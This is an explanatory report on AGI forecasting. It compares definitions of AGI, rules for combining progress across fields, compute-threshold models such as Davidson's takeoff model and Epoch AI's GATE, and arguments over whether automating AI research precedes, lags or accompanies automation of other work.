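# Whether AGI has a single timeline when AI research and other fields advance at different rates

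## What a forecast of AGI is a forecast of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across some stated range of tasks. Definitions differ over the range and over how skilled a human the AI has to match. Companies, governments and researchers usually ask for one date when AGI will arrive. A single date makes sense if AI reaches human level in most kinds of work at about the same time, but less sense if it reaches that level years apart in different fields, such as AI research and hospital work.

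The question has become more pressing because AI research may already be advancing faster than other fields. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it describes the pace of work at one AI company and doesn't directly show when an AI system will be able to run a hospital ward, or when a hospital would let it.

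A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated event. People often report only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A trajectory is the path of AI capability over time. Two forecasters can agree on the trajectory and still give different timelines because they set different capability thresholds for AGI.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a partial version called the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Such a company could still need people to decide which experiments to run, but under full automation it would need no human researchers.

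Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, professions and public bodies. It matters to forecasts because an AI system can exist for years before many people use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages: a system with the capability exists, organisations build it into their products and workflows, and the effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. In its example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

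### Four targets in use

The term "AGI" has had more than one meaning from early on. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book that emphasised the ability to learn to solve problems the system had no information about when it was built. A system could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

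How general a system is also differs from how good it is. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, emphasizes generality and thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Most people who forecast AGI today also require a high level of skill, but they disagree about how high.

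Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sets one of the most demanding standards for AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", stressing the "all" (reprinted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He said that solving a hard mathematical problem would fall short, and that the system should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, with elite athletes as the comparison, and said that robotics was still a long way off.

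By October 2026 Hassabis had brought his AGI date forward to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gave his definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities and did not mention physical skill. He may still include physical skill, but if he does not, his date may have moved partly because the target is easier.

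Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, uses a much less demanding definition. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It doesn't have to do plumbing or surgery, or produce a new theory of physics. He separately estimates two things that other people often include in the term. His "diffusion gap" is the time between AI that could do 90% of these jobs and AI that actually does half of them. His "superhuman gap" is the time until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Hassabis's Einstein standard is much closer to the end of the superhuman gap than to Alexander's AGI, so the two men use "AGI" for events that Alexander expects to be some years apart.

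The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong, has mostly given up on the word. A footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that its forecasters "basically abandon the term" and use it only to gesture at a bundle of more precise milestones. Two of these matter most here:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place this roughly at the point where a company would sooner fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
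- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's model makes this concrete: given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States.

Lifland and his co-authors forecast the two separately. They could arrive close together, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, expects them to, because a company with the first can use it to build the second. That is a claim about how AI progress works, and the definitions neither imply it nor rule it out.

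Other forecasters look at AI's effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues describe "transformative AI" as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often measure this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which no laboratory test could detect. A system that could do nearly every job might still fall short of this threshold for years if firms were slow to adopt it or regulators blocked its use.

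OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what systems can do, although it mentions the economy. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), which criticizes the whole concept as vague and self-serving, quotes the charter's wording: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Economic value only determines which work counts, so a system could qualify before economic growth has changed at all.

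### Rules for combining fields

All of these targets except the Superhuman AI Researcher cover many abilities or many fields. Setting a single date for such a target requires a rule for combining many results into one.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing an AI system on each and comparing it with a sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, which gives a profile of ten scores. They describe one hypothetical system that beats the median person in all ten faculties and is likely to do well in many real settings, and another that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample. Either could be a reasonable threshold for AGI, and they might be reached years apart. The rule for combining scores also matters. A system at the 99th percentile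 in nine faculties but only the 30th in memory would count as AGI if the rule required a high average, but not if it required beating the median in every faculty.

Current definitions of AGI contain such rules, though people rarely discuss them as rules. Hassabis requires everything, Alexander requires 90% of jobs, and the AI Futures Project requires 95%. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage once proposed ten very different tasks and counted success at eight as strong evidence of generality, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

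An example with invented dates shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose AI becomes able to do AI research in 2028, all other desk work in 2033 and physical work in 2045. Suppose also that everybody knows this and nobody disputes any of the three years. They can still disagree about when AGI arrives:

| Rule | Date of AGI |
|---|---|
| AI has transformed the first field | 2028 |
| AI can do all desk work | 2033 |
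| AI can do all work | 2045 |

The answers span 17 years only because they use different definitions of AGI. More research into AI progress would not narrow that range, because the example assumes that progress is already fully known.

A rule based on "most" work also requires choosing how to weigh the fields. If physical work makes up 60% of the value of all work, AI cannot do most economically valuable work until 2045. If physical work makes up 45%, AI passes the halfway mark in 2033, 12 years earlier. The phrase in OpenAI's charter allows either weighting, and Sarma and colleagues note that it does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

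Real forecasts are probabilities, so a forecaster who has a median date for each field cannot simply take the latest one as the median for "all fields". The median for all fields also depends on how closely progress in one field is correlated with progress in another. Suppose two fields each have an even chance of reaching their thresholds by 2033. If the two are independent, the chance that both have done so by then is one in four (0.5 × 0.5), and the chance that at least one has is three in four. If a single cause drives both, so that they always reach their thresholds at the same time, both chances are one half.

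The rule also has to specify whether one system must do everything. Alexander lets a physics AI and a separate music AI count together towards his superhuman threshold. The AGI Society was stricter when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Within days of that release, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematics problem, but it credited the proof to a different, more capable internal model. The AGI Society concluded that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

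### Three tests of coherence

Whether a single date for AGI makes sense depends on three things, and a forecast can do well on one and badly on another.

A forecast should first define its event well enough that two people with the same facts could agree on whether it has happened. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither claim could be confirmed or refuted. The AGI Society found that neither statement specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

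When a term is loosely defined, a date forecast for one event can also be applied to another. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was drafted by language models and then checked by people, explain "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways. In one place it means machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another it means systems that do most professions as well as a typical person. The 2047 survey date they give for it is for the first, harder definition.

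The AI Futures Project's threshold of 95% of remote jobs is much better in this respect, although it is a thought experiment that no one is likely to run. An event can also be well defined without happening at a single moment. Mowshowitz grants that AI will not start to improve itself at an exact moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point by which the process has clearly begun.

The second test is whether the parts arrive close enough together that the choice of rule hardly matters. If the invented dates had been 2028, 2029 and 2030, the strictest and loosest rules would differ by only two years. How close is close enough depends on how uncertain each date is. Alexander gives his own version of AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. A two-year disagreement over definitions is small next to that 18-year range, but a 17-year one is almost as large as the range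 itself. Unlike arguments over what "AGI" should mean, this test can be settled by evidence about AI progress.

Finally, people use the same date to make different kinds of decisions. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it. Labour and education policy, they argue, can follow observed changes in the economy. They also cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations depended heavily on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

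In the invented example, an official who has to protect AI companies from theft needs to be ready by 2028. A law school deciding how many students to admit cares about 2033, and about how fast law firms adopt the new systems after that. A hospital that trains nurses has until 2045 or later. If a forecaster gives all of them the middle date, 2033, the official is ready five years too late and the hospital may stop training nurses 12 years too early.

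## The view that AGI progress is one trajectory

Whether AI reaches human level in different fields at about the same time depends on what drives its progress in each. Many forecasters think most of that progress comes from a single process, in which AI systems become more capable in general and get better at law, biology or engineering as a result. They have three main reasons for this view.

### Why one process might drive every field

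AI companies mostly train large general models and sell the same ones to lawyers, chemists and programmers. When a company adds computing power or finds a better training method, all these customers get the improved model. The gains so far have been broad. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI, points out that GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent paragraph in 2019. By 2025, language models could write fluent essays, beat human experts at graduate-level science questions and excel at competition mathematics.

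Compute has also had some success as a predictor of AI progress. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the part of the human brain that handles vision had 1.6 million times as much processing power as the computer vision systems of the day. At the rate chips were improving, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and machine vision did become impressive at about that time. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which models AI's effects on the economy, cites this case along with scaling laws, simple formulas that predict a language model's performance from facts such as its size and the amount of its training data. Moravec's forecast is only one success, though, and an average score can rise while some fields barely improve.

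A different argument starts from AI research. Companies want AI that can do every economically valuable task, and building better AI is one of those tasks. BlueDot suggests it might be the only one they need to automate, because an AI that builds AI better than their top engineers could then work on whatever AI still can't do. Mowshowitz reasons the same way about the AI Futures Project's two milestones.

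If this is right, AI will be able to do the work of any other field shortly after it can automate AI research. Most of the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do legal work, for example, would then come from uncertainty about when it will be able to do AI research. This could hold even if AI had improved unevenly across fields until then. AI could be poor at law when it takes over AI research and good at it a year later.

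Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes this case in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

Today's AI systems usually need far more data than a person to learn a skill, which is a serious handicap in any field where data is scarce. Kokotajlo expects this and many other limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research, leaving systems that learn fast from all sorts of experience. On this view, inefficient learning is a research problem like any other, and the AI systems working on it would be better and faster researchers than people.

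Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who took the other side in the discussion, doubts that the acceleration will be so large. He gives software-only feedback, in which AI improves AI through better algorithms while the number of chips stays fixed, a 10–20% chance of producing a huge jump in capability within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. If Erdil is right, the case for a single trajectory rests mainly on every field using the same models.

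### The compute-threshold model

Some forecasters have turned this view into a mathematical model. Its central variable is effective compute, which combines the amount of compute used to train an AI with the quality of the algorithms. Researchers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If a better algorithm lets a company train an equally good AI with half the FLOP, the company's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

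The model has four steps:

1. Let E(t) be the effective compute of the largest training run at time t.
2. Give each task i a threshold θᵢ, the effective compute that it takes to train an AI that can do the task.
3. AI can do task i from the first moment at which E(t) reaches θᵢ. Call that date Tᵢ.
4. The share of tasks that AI can do at time t is the share with thresholds at or below E(t).

Every task has the same E(t), so AI masters tasks in the order of their thresholds. How long it takes to get from one task to the next depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how fast E(t) grows. Both are easiest to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If E(t) grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the time between two tasks is:

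T₂ − T₁ = (log₁₀ θ₂ − log₁₀ θ₁) / g

Suppose drafting a contract takes 100 times as much effective compute as summarising one, a gap of two orders of magnitude. If E(t) grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, AI will be able to draft contracts four years after it can summarise them.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used this structure to estimate the speed of "takeoff", the period between AI with a massive economic impact and AI that transforms everything. He estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks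 include all desk work and the thinking in physical jobs such as plumbing, but not the manual work.

The model takes thresholds and a growth rate as inputs. Davidson's best guess is that, using 2020 algorithms, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶ FLOP. These thresholds are four orders of magnitude apart, but he considers a gap of one to eight plausible.

The evidence for this gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might close the gap, which would put it at about five orders of magnitude. A comparison of brain size with intelligence in people and chimpanzees suggests only about two.

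For the growth rate, he breaks effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson first calculated that human investment alone would raise the total by about half an order of magnitude a year, which would close the gap in eight years. In a more detailed simulation, with extra bottlenecks but still no help from AI, closing it took about 12 years.

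Davidson then let AI take over more tasks in software research, chip design and the wider economy as E(t) rises. Research speeds up and there is more money to spend on training, so E(t) rises faster still. With this feedback, the simulation took about five years. When he ran it 10,000 times with different inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

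He assumes that AI research and chip design have slightly lower thresholds than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already do 40% of the tasks in those two areas. This is a gradual version of the argument that automating AI research leads to progress in other fields, and it doesn't depend on a single moment when AI takes over the research completely.

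It also implies, oddly, that if the threshold for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between the thresholds makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI that can help with research appears earlier. The thresholds therefore affect the path of E(t) as well as the dates people read off it.

Davidson's results give some support to forecasters who use a single date. In his main set of runs, the median year for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. When he lowered the typical compute requirement by five orders of magnitude, that median moved to 2033, while the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. A forecast would therefore be off by about a decade if it used the wrong compute requirement, but typically by only two or three years if it used the wrong milestone. However, the comparison covers only cognitive tasks, and in Davidson's overall judgement there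 is still a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 20 years.

### GATE

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the code for Davidson's model and later built its own. Erdil, who worked there at the time, explained why in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?*. Davidson's model used fixed rules for how much society would invest in AI, and those rules produced unreasonable decisions when the inputs were extreme.

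In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software. The planner also splits the available compute between training new AI and running it. It tries to give people as much consumption as possible over time, with later consumption counting for less. More compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and the planner can reinvest some of the extra output in AI.

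Three inputs determine which tasks AI can do. The first is f₀, the share of tasks that AI already does. The others are T, the effective compute at which AI can do every task, and Δ, the number of orders of magnitude below T at which the share starts to rise. Between those two points the formula is:

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

If f₀ is close to zero and Δ is four, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another quarter of all tasks. The formula is slightly simpler than the full model, in which a company can also get a weaker AI to do a harder task by using more compute to run it.

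GATE also takes economic inputs, including a starting world output of $110 trillion, a workforce of 3.6 billion, the returns to research and the cost of expanding quickly. Another important input is how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. With one illustrative setting, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks multiplies total output by only 2.25, because the other tasks limit it. A forecaster who defines AGI by economic growth may therefore have to wait until AI can do some of the hardest tasks, even though it can already do many of the others.

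Erdil recalled that the default value for T was about 10³⁶ FLOP and that the default settings led to full automation in 10 to 15 years, with large economic effects after three or four years. He warned against treating this as a prediction. He sees the model mainly as a way to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, since people may not notice how fast a future several moderate-looking assumptions jointly imply.

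### One trajectory, many dates

Both models have a single trajectory but don't give a single date for AGI. For example, T in GATE's formula could be 10³⁶ FLOP, with a gap of four orders of magnitude, f₀ near zero, and E(t) growing by half an order of magnitude a year. AI could then do half of all tasks four years after the share it can do starts to rise, 95% after about seven and a half years, and all of them after eight. A forecaster who accepts all of these numbers still has to choose one of the thresholds before giving a date for AGI.

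How much that choice matters depends on the distance between the thresholds and the growth of E(t). The table applies the formula for the time between two tasks to the range of gaps that Davidson considers plausible:

| Gap between the lower and upper threshold | E(t) grows about threefold a year | E(t) grows a hundredfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 2 years |
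| 100 million times | 16 years | 4 years |

The dates cluster if the thresholds are close together or if E(t) rises steeply. The thresholds may be close because, as Davidson notes, firms often have to redesign a job before AI can take over part of it. If the redesign is too much trouble, AI will not be worth using until it can do nearly the whole job, which moves the threshold for partial automation up towards the one for full automation.

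Erdil suspects that companies can't automate AI research without also automating much of the other work that people do remotely. If so, AI would become able to do AI research and other desk jobs at about the same time, because they require similar abilities. AI research would then be a poor early warning for other desk jobs.

However, AI may be able to learn some tasks only by training on attempts that last weeks or months before any feedback on success. Davidson calculates that the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude if the last cognitive tasks need such training and the first 20% don't.

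Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz rely mostly on steep growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the side of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is still very steep. METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic is running about twice as fast as before is evidence of steeper growth, although Mother Jones reports that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. If E(t) did grow twice as fast, every gap in the table would halve. An eight-year gap would still be four years long, so growth would have to speed up much more than that for the dates to fall close together.

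In Kokotajlo's account, progress is fastest after AI has taken over AI research. AI would then quickly master the fields that require more capability than AI research, one after another, but it might have mastered easier work years earlier. Mowshowitz expects AI research and white-collar work to be automated at about the same time, but still keeps separate timelines for AI taking over AI research, for its impact on the physical world and for the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

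### What one variable leaves out

The main objection to these models is that effective compute is not the only thing a field may lack. A robot may need recordings of physical work that nobody has made. A new drug has to go through trials, and a court can't use an AI judge until the law allows it. In the notation of the model, the date for a field becomes the latest of several dates:

date for a field = the latest of (compute date, data date, experiment date, permission date)

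Suppose that AI has enough effective compute for a medical task in 2032, but the necessary trials end in 2036. If E(t) rises more steeply and reaches the threshold in 2028, the date for the task is still 2036. Steep growth brings the dates when AI has enough compute for different tasks closer together, but it doesn't change dates set by other constraints, such as trials, unless better AI also speeds those up.

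GATE lists much of this among its limitations. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of data could make the model's dates too early, especially for work that depends on robots or physical experiments. The model also places all tasks on a single scale from simple to complex, without distinguishing manual from mental work. Epoch AI says a second dimension would take a lot of computation and be highly speculative, because nobody has good measurements of the value of physical tasks or of how robots would turn compute into work. It hopes to add data as a separate input and may add legal limits on automating jobs such as lawyer or judge.

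That is a fair defence of a first version, but it means GATE can't be used as evidence that physical and mental work will follow the same path. Davidson's model can't either, because it leaves out manual work.

Davidson replies to the concern about data that one could define a combined gap, which AI developers could cross with either more compute or more data. Rising investment and AI's own help would increase the supply of data, as they increase compute. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years. Kokotajlo's prediction that AI will learn more efficiently would be a stronger reply if correct, since a field with little data might then have enough.

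Davidson's model includes a limit on experiments because some tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. He makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up computer hardware research about a hundredfold. For software research, the scarce equipment is the compute for experiments.

His question is about what AI could do, so it mostly leaves out whether the law would allow it. He expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are no consumers to object and fewer rules. In the wider economy, he expects AI's effects to lag behind its abilities. He lengthened his takeoff estimate by roughly 30% to allow for delays in using AI and for practical work that the model omits, such as gathering data.

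Another problem with E(t) is that effective compute treats every improvement in algorithms as equally useful for all tasks. Erdil gives chess as a counterexample. Programmers steadily improved chess engines in the 1990s, but nobody would say that this brought AGI meaningfully closer.

GATE's estimates of software progress come from computer vision and language modelling, and progress towards more general abilities may not be as fast. Some improvements also only make existing abilities cheaper. If software progress helps programming much more than biology, the two fields need separate versions of E(t), which means there is more than one trajectory.

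Both models also omit AI's effect on most research outside AI. GATE holds technological progress in other areas fixed, and Davidson includes only software and hardware research. He can estimate when AI could do the cognitive tasks in a biologist's job, weighted by their economic value in 2020, but neither model can estimate when AI would transform biology.

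## The view that AI research and other fields need separate timelines

Davidson's model and GATE can't predict when AI will transform fields like biology. Some forecasters deal with such fields by making two forecasts, one for AI research and one for all the other fields that AI could transform. This approach has no established name, so this report calls it the "two-bin view".

The important quantity is the lag, the time between full automation of AI research and a stated level of automation in another field:

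lag = date for the other field − date for AI research

People who prefer separate forecasts think progress depends not only on effective compute but also on what AI companies choose to work on, how easily a computer can check the results, and who has to approve the use of AI. If they are right, a forecaster can't work out the lag between AI taking over AI research and taking over other jobs just from the effective compute each requires and how fast effective compute grows. They disagree about how long the lag will be. AI could even take over many jobs before it takes over AI research.

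The dates for AI research and for other fields both need a threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, counts AI research as fully automated when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% arbitrary and warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast just by changing the definition.

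### Why AI research might come first

AI companies have a strong reason to automate their own research before anything else, since everything they build afterwards may improve faster. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka (2025) argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is therefore trying to automate AI research, and has little reason yet to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money. Kokotajlo also said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the companies plan to automate AI research first so that they can go faster.

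AI research also produces a lot of work that a computer can check. Companies now train AI partly by having it attempt a problem many times, checking each answer automatically and reinforcing what worked. This has worked very well for mathematics and programming. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, points out that most other skills can't be checked this way. An AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn to run a profitable one by this method.

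Only part of AI research is so easy to check, however. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have an even chance of completing fairly difficult software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person years or decades, as long as the results are easy and cheap to check. Yet he puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%.

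Some of the remaining difficulty is research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument among researchers that even peer review often can't show how important an idea will be, and that only time can. If they are right, automatic checking will help AI take over much of AI research early, but it may not be enough to automate all of it.

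A further advantage is that AI researchers, unlike medical scientists, do nearly all their work on computers. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett judge that AI could use abstract reasoning alone to do only six of 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists. The most important task on the list is following strict safety procedures when handling toxic materials, which is hard for an AI to do without a physical presence in the lab.

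An AI company can start using a new AI researcher without outside approval, but a hospital usually can't do the same with an AI doctor. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, expects that some other jobs won't require government approval either, and thinks AI's success in those jobs will provide the evidence needed to get it approved elsewhere. If so, regulation would lengthen the delay in fields such as medicine but wouldn't block AI permanently.

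### Judging AI progress from one's own work

Paleka also thinks people disagree so much about AGI because most of those with timelines adjust them according to their daily experience and what the people around them think, rather than basing them on data. He guesses that people notice more AI progress the more closely their work resembles an AI researcher's, because companies have put the most effort into automating that kind of work. In 2025, he says, the only competent AI agents were basically coding agents.

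A programmer and a teacher can draw different conclusions from the same AI system. The programmer may see it take over more of the job every few months and conclude that AGI is close. The teacher may find that it writes better worksheets than last year's version but still can't manage a class, and conclude that AGI is decades away. If both give a single date for AGI, they seem to disagree about AI, but they may be giving dates for different fields.

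*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how quickly the programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his view of AI agents. In October 2025 he dismissed them as slop and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he said that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer." His experience was good evidence about programming but much weaker evidence about teaching or nursing.

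Paleka offers this as a guess and has no survey to support it. If he is right, averaging many people's AGI dates wouldn't fix the problem, because the average would depend on the mix of programmers and teachers in the sample.

### Steady progress in AI research, sudden change elsewhere

Paleka expects teaching to change more abruptly than AI research, so he does not tell the teacher to trust the slow progress in teaching.

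He reasons that the whole industry is always looking for ways to speed up AI research, so it uses most easy improvements as soon as they become available. If AI still can't do some part of that research, the problem is probably hard. In teaching or fiction writing, AI may be weak only because few people have seriously tried to improve it. Companies could make a lot of progress quickly once they turned to these fields, especially with AI researchers to help them.

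Paleka therefore predicts that for a year or two, publicly available AI models will be capable of much better work on tasks unrelated to AI research than anyone has gotten from them. Suppose the best available model could do half of a writer's work with the right training and tools, but existing products do only a tenth. The writer would see little change for two years and then a great deal in a few months, so a forecast based on those two years would badly underestimate the change.

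This story relies on a change in how AI improves. Paleka divides its history into three phases:

- Before 2019, developers trained AI on data for a specific task or wrote the code for that task themselves.
- From 2019 to 2023, they trained models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and the models improved at almost everything without anyone aiming at each skill.
- Since then, developers have again aimed at particular skills, using carefully chosen data and simulated tasks for AI to practise on.

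He expects another period of broader gains as training on simulated tasks improves, but doubts that it will lift every field as the internet data did, because the skills that AI still lacks are more specialised and have less in common. If he is right, the same model could improve much faster at programming than at legal work for years.

The weakest part of the argument may be its assumption that AI companies will neglect other fields. Paleka makes an exception for work that brings in money, which could be a large exception. Erdil and Barnett think that companies will earn more by automating ordinary office tasks, such as browsing the web and using commercial software, than by building brilliant scientific reasoners. Companies that compete for those customers will find many of the easy improvements early, and office workers will see steadier progress. Paleka's prediction is more convincing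 for fields where there is little money to be made, and he applies it only to intellectual work. He also isn't sure that the automation of AI research will be smooth throughout.

### Other fields many years behind

Other people expect AI research to advance quickly while most of the world changes slowly. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI causing human extinction have very short AGI timelines but very long timelines for AI transforming the real world.

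She shows how much this matters with a thought experiment. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year:

- On a "fast takeoff" view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes. It then produces technologies that would have taken people centuries, perhaps within months or even days.
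- On a "slow takeoff" view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and power before progress speeds up so much, and the whole change takes some years.
- Many sceptics think that research would go only modestly faster, or that AI would just keep it from slowing down.

All three groups could give 2028 as their date for AGI. Cotra describes the long-lag view but doesn't share it, because she expects automated AI research to speed up progress massively.

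In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord gives a reason why even an extremely intelligent AI might take years to transform other fields. He compares an AI that became superintelligent in a data centre to a brilliant student who has just finished university. The student might be the best applicant for any job in journalism, politics or business, but would still be applying for entry-level jobs. Apple wouldn't make the student its chief executive, because running Apple requires knowing the company's culture and having built relationships and trust with people.

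Some of this experience may take a fixed amount of calendar time. A chief executive learns from living through a business cycle, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the cycle. Ord guesses that an AI might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level after joining a company. He counts this separately from the time companies take to start using the AI. Fields that need laboratory work or legal approval could face further delays.

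AI has some advantages over the student. Thousands of copies could work in different companies and share what they learn, and they might practise in simulations or learn more from each experience than people do. However, even thousands of copies can't gain experience of events that haven't happened yet. Ord's range is a personal judgement. Its upper end is 40 times its lower end, so it is better evidence that jobs differ than that a typical lag will be long.

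Alexander's forecasts imply a long delay in the spread of human-level AI through the economy. His median estimate is four years for the superhuman gap and longer for the diffusion gap, so superhuman AI would probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading.

### Ordinary work before research

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, which is the reverse of the usual order. They expect most of the economy's transformation to come from this broad automation.

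Their economic argument starts from how little research and development (R&D) has contributed to growth in the United States. Labour productivity there grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that private and public R&D together accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly a fifth. About half came from capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment), and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D. An AI that could do both R&D and ordinary jobs would therefore create more value, and earn more for its owner, in ordinary jobs.

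These figures cover all R&D, and AI research could be an exception because it can improve the AI that does it. Erdil and Barnett accept that if software progress depended only on researchers' effort, AI that improves its own software would be about as likely as not to produce runaway progress. But researchers also need compute to run experiments. Erdil and Barnett note that compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the experiments matter.

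How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below one, a shortage of one input eventually stops progress, however much there is of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If research effort and compute start with equal weight in the standard formula, then at 0.7 even unlimited research effort would raise research output only about fivefold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself, so 0.7 could be quite wrong.

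In 2025 they also argued that researchers had automated a lot of programming without dramatically speeding up science. METR more recently estimated that AI development at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. This is some evidence against their argument, although a doubling is still well below the fivefold limit.

They also argue that to take over research completely, AI would need to manage long projects, use complicated software, work with people and often handle equipment. An AI that could do all this, they argue, could probably do many routine jobs too.

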